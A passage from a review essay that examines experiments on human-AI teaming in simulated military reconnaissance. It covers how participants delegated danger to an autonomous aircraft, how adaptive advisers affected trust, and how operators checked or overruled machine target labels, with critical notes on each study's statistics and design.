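Participants lost no points for damage to the agent unless it was destroyed, in which case they lost 300. If they lost their own aircraft, they forfeited the whole 700-point health bonus and another 400 points, for a total of 1,100. The researchers had therefore fixed the values that the expected-loss rule needs, making the human's aircraft worth nearly four times the agent's. In the worked example over the strait, the pilot was worth 20 times as much as the machine.

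Under this scoring, the reward for identifying a weapon was a poor reason to fly into range, because losing one health point cancelled the reward for 14 weapons. Saving time was a better reason, since a health point was worth less than five seconds. The team earned the time bonus only if it identified every target and every weapon. The agent could not identify all the weapons in four minutes by itself, so a participant who wanted the bonus had to make some of the close passes.

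That made the time bonus a gamble. Suppose a participant expects to lose 3 health points, worth 210 points in the score, by helping with the weapons. If the team would then finish 30 seconds early, the bonus is 450 points, and helping raises the expected score as long as the chance of finishing is above about 47 per cent. If the team would finish only 15 seconds early, the chance has to be above 93 per cent. The fastest team finished 84 seconds early and earned 1,260 points, more than the health bonus for an undamaged aircraft. Many other teams lost more points to damage than they gained from the time bonus.

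Participants could also leave all the danger to the agent. Those who did typically scored around 1,300, which Bowers and colleagues break down as 600 for identifying all the targets and 700 for full health. This breakdown includes no points for the weapons that the agent identified, so the total is probably a rough figure.

### Who went in

The document and practice groups ordered the agent to look for weapons more often than the control group did (p = 0.021), and less often ordered it to look only for targets (p = 0.0007). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if familiarization had no effect. The study reports about 15 p-values and uses a threshold of 0.05 for each, which makes false positives more likely. A strict correction for 15 tests would require a p-value of about 0.003 or less, and only the result for target-only orders meets it. But an agent ordered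 to look for weapons cannot also be on target-only orders, so the two results reflect much the same behaviour and support each other.

An agent ordered to look for weapons may not reach them before the participant does. The agent identified a larger share of the team's weapons in the document group than in the others, but over all four rounds the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115). The difference was clearer in the first two rounds (p = 0.0199), although the paper's hypotheses did not single out those rounds. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that familiarization changed what people ordered than that it changed who flew into range.

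The control group moved the same way in later rounds. Familiarization seems to have mainly saved participants the roughly two rounds, or eight minutes of play, that it took to discover that the agent could take the hits. That delay matters little in a game, but a crew over the strait would have to learn the same thing from real damage, perhaps to its own aircraft.

In interviews, 13 participants, nine of them from the document group, said that knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses had helped them divide the work. This is unsurprising, since the document group had read that the agent handled weapons well and then gave it the job that involved weapons. The result shows that people will act on such information, at least when the scoring favours it. The game gave participants little reason to be reluctant to rely on a machine, so it does not show whether they would overcome such reluctance.

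Average scores hardly differed. The control group scored 1,275, the document group 1,287 and the practice group 1,295. The gap between the highest and lowest is worth less than a third of a health point. Sending the agent into danger more often did not make teams more successful overall. This may reflect the scoring more than the tactic, because teams could lose the points they saved on health by taking longer.

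### Whether the document made people too cautious

Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document biased its readers towards risk-averse behaviour and kept them from high scores. They argue that the document group kept to the safe strategy, settled at around 1,300 points, and rarely made the close passes that could have earned the time bonus. The group's scores did vary less, with a standard deviation of 140, compared with 236 for the control group and 253 for the practice group.

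However, the difference in spread was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). With 20 people in a group, a few very good or very bad players can account for much of the difference. The document may still have had this effect, since a small experiment can miss a real one, but the claim rests only on a pattern in the scores and the researchers' interpretation of how the players earned them.

The caution also may not have been excessive. Participants who sent the agent on all the dangerous passes scored 1,300, slightly above every group's average, and avoided the bad rounds. The document group had the highest average in the final round. Sending the agent meant missing the high scores, but a commander with real pilots would probably prefer the same average result with fewer disasters.

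Participants who read the document apparently chose the safe strategy even though the payment scheme gave them a reason to gamble. The top 20 per cent of participants received a 25 per cent bonus, while those with poor scores earned no less than those with middling ones.

"Risk-averse" is also only half accurate, because these participants avoided danger to themselves by accepting more of it for the agent. Bowers and colleagues say that familiarization raised participants' tolerance for risk to the agent. Someone who read only that the document made people cautious might expect them to have kept both aircraft out of range.

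### How much control the participants kept

All three groups left the agent in Priorities mode more than 70 per cent of the time. Most participants therefore decided when the agent should accept danger but left the flying to the agent.

The document group steered the agent directly with Override more than the other groups did (p = 0.031). It made less use of Auto (p = 0.025), the mode in which the agent decides for itself whether to go after weapons. The practice group used Auto more, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014), and eight of its members called the mode effective, compared with two people in the other groups combined. Six people in the document and control groups said they avoided Auto because they did not understand it and did not want to risk trying it in a round that counted. The document had included the formulas behind Auto, but most participants found them too complicated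 to use while playing.

Bowers and colleagues report the wrong degrees of freedom for two of these tests. In an analysis of variance, the degrees of freedom are a pair of numbers that reflect how many groups and people are compared. For three groups and 60 people, the pair should be 2 and 57, but the paper prints 1 and 3. With 1 and 3, the p-values for Auto mode would be about 0.14 and 0.12, and neither result would be significant. With 2 and 57, they are 0.024 and 0.014, almost exactly as published, so the error looks like a misprint that doesn't affect the findings.

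Practice made people willing to use Auto, but it didn't clearly make them better at predicting the agent. In a three-question quiz about what the agent would do next, the document group averaged 1.85 correct answers, the practice group 1.84 and the control group 1.50, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.37). Only 60 per cent of the document group correctly predicted whether the agent would fly towards a single nearby target or a distant cluster, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. People who let an agent decide when to enter danger may have little idea of how it will decide. The practice group also used Auto less in the later rounds (p = 0.05), perhaps because they had seen enough of the agent's choices to want to make those choices themselves.

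Some participants gave no orders in four rounds, while others steered the agent almost constantly, and the level of control had no significant effect on the score. However, seven participants gave the agent so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage or failed the round. Directing how the agent approached danger put them in more danger themselves. A pilot directing an uncrewed aircraft from a nearby cockpit would face the same problem, unlike an operator at a ground station.

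### Toughness and expendability

Participants may have sent the agent on the close pass because it was tougher than their own aircraft, because they lost fewer points if it was destroyed, or because it was a machine. The experiment never varied one of these without the others, so its results cannot be used to tell which reason mattered. A participant who sent the agent because its loss mattered less, rather than because it could survive, might send it even if it were certain to be shot down.

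Researchers could separate the two by running the same game with equally tough aircraft, and again with equal penalties for losing them. They could also tell some participants that another person was flying the second aircraft. If people still sent it in because it was tougher, the results would have little to do with autonomy. Real uncrewed aircraft are often cheap and fragile, so it matters whether people would send a machine into danger when it is expendable but not tough.

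The game also left out misidentification. A sensor within range of a target always identified it correctly, so a wrong label could never get a fishing crew killed or let a missile boat through. Nobody fired at anything the team identified. Participants had no reason to consider whether they would see more from their own cockpit than the agent would, although this is the strongest reason for a pilot to go in. The results therefore concern only exposure to danger, not whether the same people would have let the agent decide what was hostile. None of the participants took part as a soldier with a duty to a crew or a civilian.

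### When the person is on board

In an earlier experiment from the same university, the human and the autopilot shared a simulated aircraft, so they faced the same danger and could divide only the work of avoiding it. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, built a cabin to resemble a small tilting-rotor aircraft and projected a view of the sea off San Diego in front of it. The 27 participants whose data they analysed had to find enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. The researchers wanted to know whether people without pilot training could do such a mission with an AI flying the aircraft, and 22 of the participants had no flying experience.

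Each participant flew with four versions of the autopilot, once with 10 slow ships to sort and once with 20 faster ones. The slides on the study, *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots* by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, set out who had authority over the route and who had to keep the aircraft out of weapon range.

| Autopilot mode | Authority over the route | Responsibility for avoiding weapons |
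|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Human | Human |
| Collaborative | Shared, and the autopilot can refuse a request | Human |
| Collision avoidance | Human | Shared |
| Search optimization | Human, with suggestions from the autopilot | Human |

Participants clearly liked collision avoidance best. They could go where they wanted while the autopilot steered round weapon ranges, and they said this let them think further ahead. They disliked the collaborative mode, in which the autopilot could reject a waypoint without explanation. That mode left the human responsible for avoiding weapons but let the autopilot refuse the manoeuvre that would avoid them. This could be seen as a moral crumple zone, although participants complained about the missing explanations, not about who would take the blame. Kolb, Jimenez Cortes and colleagues also studied the waypoint mode, in which a person has to intervene to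 keep the aircraft from flying over areas that would damage it.

These preferences come from a questionnaire and interviews, and the modes differed in several ways. Participants may have preferred collision avoidance because it protected them, left them in charge, or drew its planned path on the screen. Agbeyibor and colleagues acknowledge that their design limited the comparison between modes. They also report that participants without AI experience were less satisfied with the autopilot, having expected more of it, but only six participants had any such experience.

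The collision avoidance mode used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that corrects steering that would take the aircraft across a boundary. For one ship, the rule limits how fast the aircraft may approach the edge of the ship's weapon range, and the limit tightens as the aircraft gets closer. If the limit is a tenth of the remaining distance per second, the aircraft can approach at 100 metres per second from a kilometre outside the edge, at 10 metres per second from 100 metres, and not at all at the edge. In practice, the aircraft turns and flies round the weapon range, and otherwise follows the route the person asked for.

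If the model of the aircraft is accurate, the rule guarantees that an aircraft that starts outside the boundary will stay outside it. But the autopilot in the simulator received every ship's position and weapon range. A real crew would have to identify a ship's weapon to know how large a circle to draw, and that may be the reason for the flight. The guarantee is most useful for ships the team has already identified.

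Agbeyibor's doctoral research took both ideas further. *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, a November 2025 announcement from Georgia Tech, describes a later experiment that used barrier functions whose safety margins adapted to the operator's attention. How near the autopilot takes a person to danger would then depend partly on a measure of how closely that person is watching. The abstract reports that the method improved safety while maintaining mission efficiency. In another experiment, with several agents on a reconnaissance mission, performance and teamwork improved when the agents showed more of their plans, reasoning and uncertainty. The abstract gives no figures for either result, so the size of the gains is unclear.

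### Trading health for time

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Michigan experiment in which the player is a soldier searching a town for gunmen with a drone and an armoured robot. The drone scans each site and reports the chance that someone dangerous is inside. The player then chooses whether to use the armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds and removes the danger, or go straight in and lose 5 health points if there is a gunman. A software agent recommends one of the two options, but the player decides. Each player makes this choice 40 times.

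Players had 25 minutes, and 23 of the 40 sites held a threat. Using the robot at every site would take 10 of those minutes. If a player never used it, the soldier would lose 115 health points, which would be fatal if health starts at 100, as the percentage scale suggests. Unlike the Georgia Tech game, this one has no penalty for damage to the robot, so the only drawback of using it is the time it takes.

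The model behind the game gives health a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives time the rest, 1 − w. In the simulated version, an unprotected encounter costs 10 units of health and the robot costs 10 units of time. Going in alone therefore has an expected cost of 10 × w × the chance of a threat, while using the robot costs 10 × (1 − w). The robot is worth waiting for when

chance of a threat > (1 − w) ÷ w

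| Weight on health | Chance of a threat that justifies the robot |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never justified |
| 0.6 | Above 67% |
| 0.7 | Above 43% |
| 0.9 | Above 11% |

Two reasonable people can therefore be right to make opposite decisions about the same site. If the drone reports a 50 per cent chance of a gunman, someone with a weight of 0.7 should wait for the robot and someone with a weight of 0.6 should go in. An agent with a fixed weight will give one of them what looks like bad advice, however accurate the drone is.

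Bhat and colleagues also model how the player's trust responds to the advice. Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on two running totals, one for successes and one for failures. A player who starts with totals of 6 and 4 has an average trust of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. If a success adds 1 to this player's first total and a failure adds 2 to the second, one piece of good advice would raise average trust from 0.6 to 0.64, and one piece of bad advice would lower it from 0.6 to 0.5. In the model, the player follows the recommendation outright with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise they decide for themselves, usually choosing the option with the lower expected cost by their own weights.

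The agent can infer the player's weights from those choices using inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to a health weight of 0.3 and one of 0.7, and the player's trust is 0.5. At a site with a 50 per cent chance of a threat, it recommends going in alone. If the player refuses and calls the robot, the probability that the weight is 0.7 should rise above 99 per cent, because someone who cared little about health would almost never do that. If the player goes in, that probability drops only to about 41 per cent, since the player may have trusted the advice. The agent therefore learns much more about an operator's priorities from a refusal than from compliance, and very little from an operator who always complies.

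### An adviser that shares the operator's priorities

In the simulations, a mismatch between the agent's priorities and the simulated player's reduced trust mainly when danger was common. With a threat at 30 per cent of sites, trust stayed fairly high even when the two weighed health differently. At 70 per cent, a cautious player paired with a risk-taking agent ended the mission with very little trust in the agent.

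Trust was generally low when both the player and the agent were extremely risk-averse, even though their priorities matched. The agent chose what was best on average, but the player judged each recommendation by what happened next. If a site has a 30 per cent chance of a threat, a very cautious agent recommends sending the robot, but seven times in ten the site is empty and the wait looks like a mistake. Something similar could happen over the strait, where most close passes by an uncrewed aircraft might find only nets, and a pilot who judges by results might stop sending it even though sending it was right.

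*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tests whether real people behave this way in two experiments with a total of 54 students. Each student played three missions, each with a different agent. One agent assumed that the student shared its own fixed weights. Another learned the student's weights but used them only to predict the student's trust and choices. The third, the adaptive agent, learned the student's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, the agents started from weights that fitted earlier players, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, they started by treating all weights as equally likely.

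| Measure | Fixed weights, no learning | Fixed weights, learns to predict | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed start (30 students): average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed start: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed start: performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed start (24 students): average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uninformed start: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
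| Uninformed start: performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

After an uninformed start, students trusted the adaptive agent much more than the other two and followed its advice more often, and both differences were highly significant. They also reported a lower workload. After an informed start, trust and agreement were nearly identical for all three agents, and students said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on the one that learned nothing. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive agent's small adjustments may have made it seem unpredictable.

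The benefit of adapting therefore depended on how bad the alternative was. An agent that regards all weights as equally likely starts with an average of 0.5, and the fixed agents kept that weight. Under the simulation's penalties, a weight of 0.5 means never waiting for the robot. If the agents in the experiment used similar penalties, the adaptive agent was compared with agents that kept telling the soldier to go in unprotected, in a town where more than half the sites held a gunman, so students had good reason to distrust them. A sensible starting weight produced at least as much trust as adaptation did, although this compares two different sets of students.

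In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) had found the same pattern among 12 engineering students. The researchers were still collecting data, so some or all of the 12 may be among the later 24, and the results are not clearly independent confirmation. The user study in the 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues also has the same 24 participants and figures as the second experiment by Bhat and Shi.

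More trust did not measurably improve mission performance. Bhat and colleagues scored performance by remaining health and time, weighted by each student's stated priorities, and found no significant difference between the agents in either experiment. They explain that the drone's report usually gave students enough information to decide for themselves, so students acted in much the same way whichever agent advised them. Agreement rose because the adaptive agent's recommendations moved closer to the students' choices. The results suggest that the soldier's exposure depended on the student's own priorities and very little on trust in the adviser.

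This could change if the operator had less information. A pilot with no threat estimate of their own, or no time to read one, would have to rely on the recommendation, and an adaptive agent would base that recommendation on the pilot's own priorities. This is harmless if those priorities are sound, but an agent that learns from a pilot who cares more about finishing early than about getting hit will recommend dangerous passes, and the pilot will probably trust it for doing so. Bhat and colleagues point out that an operator's personal values may not be the best ones for the task, and they suggest, but did not test, a compromise between fixed and fully adapted weights.

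## Experiments on relying on a machine's identification

The players in the Georgia Tech game never had to doubt a label, because a sensor within range was always right. Other researchers give a person a machine that labels targets or locations and is set to be wrong a known share of the time, then record whether the person accepts a label, checks it or overrules it.

A person reviewing a machine's labels can err by accepting a wrong one or overruling a right one. How often people agree with the machine is therefore a poor measure of how well they review its labels. A better measure is their score compared with what the machine would have scored alone. A pilot over the strait who reviews every label and does no better than the software adds delay and someone who can be blamed for mistakes, but doesn't make the fishing crew any safer.

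### Advice, consent and veto

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four ways of sharing the job between human and machine. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves over a desert town and photographed possible targets. The participant had to make sure each target was correctly marked as friendly, neutral or enemy, then choose a road with no enemies on it for a friendly convoy. Each participant completed one five-minute mission in each mode, in varying order.

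| Mode | What the software does | What the person does | Targets correct | Workload score | Wrong road chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Photographs the target | Chooses a label and confirms it | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 people |
| Advice | Also suggests a label | Chooses a label and confirms it | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | Also selects the label in the menu | Confirms or changes it | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
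| Veto | Also confirms the label | Nothing, but may change it | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

In each mission the drones flew past 2 of 26 targets without photographing them. In the three modes with labels, they also mislabelled 2 of the 24 they photographed. The researchers had told participants to expect about one mistake in ten.

Participants were significantly more accurate, and reported less stress and workload, in the consent and veto modes than in the other two. The gap between advice and consent is surprising because in both modes the person saw the same label and had to confirm it. The only difference was that in consent mode the software had already selected the label in the menu, and this default raised accuracy by four percentage points. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that it saved effort, which people could spend on supervising the drones. Alternatively, people may simply have kept more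 of the labels, most of which were right.

The gain looks modest compared with the software's score alone. If the score counts all 26 targets, the software would have got 22 right by itself, or 84.6 per cent. Participants did no better than that in the manual and advice modes, and got about one more target right in the consent and veto modes. They knew the software would make mistakes, but left most of its four errors uncorrected.

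The average also doesn't show which mistakes went uncorrected. As the software did more, more participants left wrong labels uncorrected. This was most common in the veto mode, where participants also found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues attribute this to complacency and automation bias. But "automation bias" does not fit the mistakes of participants who never opened the photograph, because they had no contrary evidence to ignore. Nothing in the veto mode prompted them to look, but a designer could change that.

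The researchers conclude that software should find the targets and that a person should consent to each identification. That is sensible advice, but the evidence for consent over veto is weaker than it looks. The two modes did not differ significantly in accuracy. The convoy decision, which was the purpose of the mission, went wrong so rarely that even the largest difference, four people against none, could easily be due to chance (an exact paired test gives p = 0.125). The paper is also inconsistent about which mode led people to correct the most wrong labels. Its results imply that it was advice, while its discussion says it was consent, though veto was the worst in both.

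Another problem is that Rebensky and colleagues dropped six people because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were at least two standard deviations from the average. People who rely on the machine far more or far less than everyone else are probably the most important ones to include in a study of reliance. More than half of the remaining 41 also had no experience with drones.

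Trust ratings hardly differed between the modes (p = 0.262), but participants rated consent the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, and advice the least, at 3.3. Some disliked the veto mode because the drones made the choices and participants only reviewed them. In consent mode, a pilot over the strait would see "hostile" already in the box and confirm it with one click. The experiment suggests that this would speed up the work and perhaps improve average results, but it gives less reason to think that the pilot would catch the wrong label on the fishing boat.

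### When a check is worth making

Looking at the evidence takes time, so checking every label is not always right. A check is worth making when

chance that the label is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose that a wrong label does 100 points of harm and that a check catches three out of four wrong labels. If the machine is right 84 per cent of the time, a check is worth 0.16 × 0.75 × 100 = 12 points. If it is right 67 per cent of the time, the value rises to about 25 points. An operator who loses 15 points to each check should therefore check only the less accurate machine's labels, but this requires knowing which machine they have.

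Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, used those two levels of reliability without telling participants what they were. Twelve people, mostly with backgrounds in science or engineering, worked with a simulated system that labeled satellite data as showing troop movement or not. Two new labels appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could open a review screen with a visual image, a thermal image, other satellite data and the system's stated confidence, then agree or disagree with the label. They could also ignore the label and work on a second task, choosing places on a map for the satellites to photograph next. Each person used a different version of the system on each of four separate days.

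The researchers mainly wanted to predict trust. They collected a trust rating every 45 seconds, 2,304 in all, and fitted a model to signals from the brain, heart, skin, lungs and eyes, together with personal background and what people clicked on. On trials not used to fit the model, it accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in trust, with a typical error of 13 per cent of the scale. It was less accurate for people whose data had not been used in the fitting. The share of labels that a person reviewed was one of the useful predictors, but the researchers did not report how that share changed with reliability. The study therefore shows that checking is associated with trust, but not whether people checked the less reliable system more.

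During training, the researchers told participants that the system had access to additional satellite information they could not see. Participants whose images contradicted the label therefore had a fair reason to accept it anyway. Software over the strait may similarly combine radar, radio signals and old sightings that never reach the pilot's screen. An experimenter who records only the click cannot tell whether a pilot who defers to the software against the video is biased or is right that it has more information.

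Reliability can also differ between machines in one team. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a final report to the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four drones. Software marked each target as enemy or friendly, and the student could accept the label or first view a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For half the students all four drones were always right, while for the others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Within each half, some students learned every drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after each answer, and the rest got neither.

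The sensible strategy is to check only the bad drone. Suppose each drone labels 10 targets, the bad one gets 3 wrong, and the operator has time to check 10 photographs. An operator who checks only the bad drone's photographs will catch all three mistakes, as long as the photographs show clearly what the targets are, while one who spreads the checks evenly over the drones will catch 0.75 on average.

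Students without the information checked and trusted all four drones about equally. Shaw calls this system-wide trust, the opposite of the specific trust that the pilot over the strait needs. Students with the information could say which drone was bad and adjusted their trust ratings to fit each drone, but their accuracy was only slightly higher and followed much the same pattern. Because the informed students received both the accuracy rates and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

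Older work on identification aids was more hopeful than this result. As Shaw recounts, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce found in 2007 that feedback about performance led to fewer poor decisions about when to use an automated aid in a target-detection task. Keller and Rice found in 2010 that one unreliable aid lowered people's trust in other, similar aids. In later related experiments, people became more accurate when they knew that the aids were perfect, but mostly kept treating them as one system. Shaw's students did much the same in a more realistic task. Feedback still seems to help people judge a machine, but less than the 2007 finding suggested, at least when an operator must judge several machines separately.

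People may also check more when they have more to lose. In another of Shaw's experiments, 30 participants each received $50 and defended one zone against simulated aircraft while an autonomous partner defended another. Those who scored too low lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. The $40 group intervened more often in the partner's zone, even though destroying an enemy there earned more points if the partner did it. Shaw concludes that high stakes may lead people to rely on automation too little. But more enemies got through in the partner's zone than in the participants' own, so some of the interventions may have been reasonable. The experiment also tested interception rather than identification, and the risk of losing $40 poorly represents the risk to a fishing crew.

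### What an explanation adds

A machine's overall accuracy rate does not show operators which of its identifications are wrong, but an explanation might. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Is It My looks?* with 61 students at a military college in the United States, whose average age was 19. Each student searched 15 buildings in a simulated town behind a scout robot that declared every building safe or dangerous, and then entered with or without protective gear. The robot was wrong about 3 of the 15. In half of the eight missions it gave only its verdict, and in the other half it also stated how confident it was, for example 78 per cent.

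| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that students trusted the robot too much when it gave no confidence figure, and that the figure brought their compliance close to the robot's true reliability of 80 per cent. But too much compliance cannot explain a score of 69 per cent, because a student who followed the robot every time would have scored 80. Students overruled the robot on about 11 decisions in 100 and scored 11 points lower than it would have alone, so they must have been wrong nearly every time they overruled it.

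With the confidence figure they overruled it about twice as often, on 21 decisions in 100, and ended up 5 points above it. That works out at about 13 good corrections and 8 bad ones. In a single mission, they caught about two of the robot's three mistakes and wrongly overruled about one of its twelve correct verdicts. (This assumes that wearing gear in a safe building counted as an incorrect decision.)

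Matching compliance to reliability is therefore the wrong goal. An operator who follows an 80 per cent reliable robot on a random 80 per cent of decisions will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for always following it. To benefit from overruling the robot, the operator needs some way to tell its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

Some of the mistakes students made without the confidence figure may have been reasonable caution. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds, while an injury added 3 minutes, so to save time a student should have worn it whenever the chance of danger was above 40 ÷ 180, or 22 per cent. If the robot was equally likely to be wrong whether it reported danger or safety, about 20 per cent of the buildings it reported as safe were dangerous, so the choice was close. Students could not wear the gear everywhere,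 because that would have used up the whole ten minutes allowed for the mission. A confidence figure is especially useful in close decisions, since a small change in the odds can change the best choice.

Students who saw the figure also trusted the robot more but obeyed it less, so a commander who surveyed them about trust alone would have misjudged what they were going to do. They felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at naming its broken parts. They could tell from the figure when to doubt the robot but not why, which would be little help to whoever had to repair it. An apology with a promise to learn from the mistake had no significant effect on any measure.

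The confidence figure worked because the robot's one faulty sensor sometimes conflicted with the others, which lowered the figure just when the robot was wrong. If software misidentified a crane as a launcher with 95 per cent confidence, the figure would not warn the pilot, and it could even do harm by leading the pilot not to open the video.

In an earlier study, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) recruited 160 people online and gave each of them one of six robots. Three of the robots were always right. The other three had a camera that could miss gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Each robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence figure, or with a list of what each sensor had found. Explanations improved people's understanding, their trust and the team's performance. The robots never called a safe building dangerous,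 so people could always believe a warning and needed to doubt only a verdict of "safe". A list of sensor findings suits this kind of fault because it gives people a chance to work out that the camera is unreliable.

But more information can make people less critical. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes two experiments in which people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent proposed changes of route. They had to accept or reject each proposal, and some of the proposals were wrong. The researchers treated accepting a wrong proposal as a sign of complacency. They varied how much of the agent's reasoning people could see. In one experiment people had information only about their current route, and in the other they also had information about the proposed alternative.

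When people knew only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. Adding information that made the situation ambiguous raised complacency again, lowered performance, and made people's trust match the agent's reliability less closely. In the experiment where people knew about both routes, seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference. Ambiguous information still seemed to encourage complacency, since people decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals also mattered more in this experiment.

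The results apply to the strait only by analogy, because choosing a road differs from identifying a target. The pattern does fit the confidence experiments. Reasoning helps when the person has little else to go on and it exposes a bad proposal. If the added details support both accepting and refusing, they give no clear reason to refuse, and accepting is easiest. Wright and colleagues are unsure whether people who went along with the same agent in earlier experiments were complacent or realised that they knew too little to overrule it. More facts about the surroundings would help with the lack of knowledge but not necessarily with the complacency.

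### Why the experiments disagree

People caught about two-thirds of the machine's mistakes in one experiment and very few in another. Most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers gave them to work with.

| Study | Machine right | What people knew about its reliability | What doubting it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebensky and colleagues | About 92% | About 90%, overall | Opening a photograph while watching four video feeds |
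| Shaw | 70% for one drone, 100% for three | Each drone's rate, for half the students | Viewing a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds |
| Rindfuss and colleagues | 67% or 84% | Confidence statements, which did not always match reliability | Opening a review screen and leaving the map |
| Wang and colleagues | 80% | Confidence in each verdict, in half the missions | Spending 40 seconds on protective gear |

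The students following the scout robot could not look into a building before they entered it. Without the confidence figure, they had no evidence for overruling the robot and could only guess, which may explain why they were so bad at deciding when to overrule it. The drone supervisors had photographs to check, but an overall error rate did not help them choose which ones to open, as a figure for each label can.

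Time also limited checking. Rebensky's participants had about 12 seconds per photographed target, while also watching for targets the drones had missed. A slower mission might have produced more corrections in the veto mode. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) report that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while rating the AI as less useful. If that holds for target identification, pilots with a low opinion of the software may still rely on it when a dozen contacts appear at once.

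When the results are applied outside the laboratory, the share of targets that are hostile may distort them most. In the multi-drone missions, 10 of 24 targets were enemies. Suppose the software is right 92 per cent of the time about hostile and neutral targets alike. With that mix, about 89 per cent of its "hostile" labels are correct, and a person who accepts them all does fairly well. If only 5 in 100 vessels in the strait are hostile, the same software produces 4.6 correct "hostile" labels and 7.6 false ones for every 100 vessels, so only 38 per cent are correct and a person who accepts them all is wrong more often than right.

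Researchers include so many enemies because a short mission with one hostile target would yield almost no data. But an experiment designed this way can correctly measure the software's accuracy and how often the operator agrees with it, and still give a poor estimate of how many fishing boats the team would report as hostile.

### From the laboratory to the operations room

Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2015 and August 2025. Only 12 per cent were set in aviation, the military or defence, compared with 19 per cent in games and entertainment. The review did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so its counts show what researchers have worked on, not how strong the evidence is. Its search used the phrases "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration", so it could easily have missed older work that used the word "automation". Kargarnovin and colleagues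 report a shift since 2020 towards applied, high-stakes settings, but still call for studies that follow teams over time and in their real surroundings.

The identification experiments described here might mislead because most participants were novices at the task. Even at the military college, only three of the 61 students had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. In one study of people working with robots, short explanations helped novices, while more detail slowed experts down. We therefore can't tell from the student results whether a trained image analyst would gain less from a confidence figure or use it better.

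The review also covers work in which an update made an AI more accurate but made the human-AI team perform worse, because people had learned where the old version failed and the new version failed elsewhere. None of the identification experiments tested this, since no machine changed during a session. Armed forces that retrain their software between missions will regularly create this problem. A pilot who has learned that the software confuses cranes with launchers could keep checking for that error after an update has fixed it, and miss the errors the new version makes.

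Trust may also be slow to return after a failure. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a study of advice-taking in which people's trust fell quickly when an AI's accuracy dropped and recovered only partly when its accuracy returned to normal. A week of poor accuracy could leave a crew ignoring correct labels for some time afterward. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can show trust falling, but not how long it stays low in a unit that works with the same system every day.

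The machines in these experiments were simulated. The researchers fixed the error rate in advance in the drone and satellite tasks, and they designed the scout robot's fault. None of the experiments tested trained analysts with a modern image classifier or a language model that writes out its reasons. A real classifier's mistakes might come in clusters, for example when haze settles over the strait or an enemy repaints its boats. Ten wrong labels in a row would be easier to notice than ten scattered over a month, but they would also do more harm before anyone noticed. A language model might justify a wrong label as fluently as a right one, in which case its explanation would not help analysts tell the two apart, as the scout robot's confidence figure did.

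Errors in real operations may also be much rarer. Laboratory machines are wrong between 8 and 33 per cent of the time because researchers need mistakes to study. Wright and colleagues, summarising research that goes back to 1993, list inexperience, a high workload and a consistently reliable system as conditions that encourage people to trust a machine too much. An analyst who has confirmed 500 correct labels in a row is worse placed to notice the next wrong one than a student who expects two errors in five minutes. But the analyst also knows that someone may die, and Shaw's participants intervened more when they had more money at stake.

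These influences have opposing effects, so the laboratory percentages poorly predict how many mistakes a real crew would catch. Some of the mechanisms should carry over better to real crews. Students and analysts alike are unlikely to correct a label that nothing prompts them to open, and training will not help them identify a wrong label if the screen shows nothing that distinguishes it from a right one.

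## Experiments and surveys on the use of force and on blame

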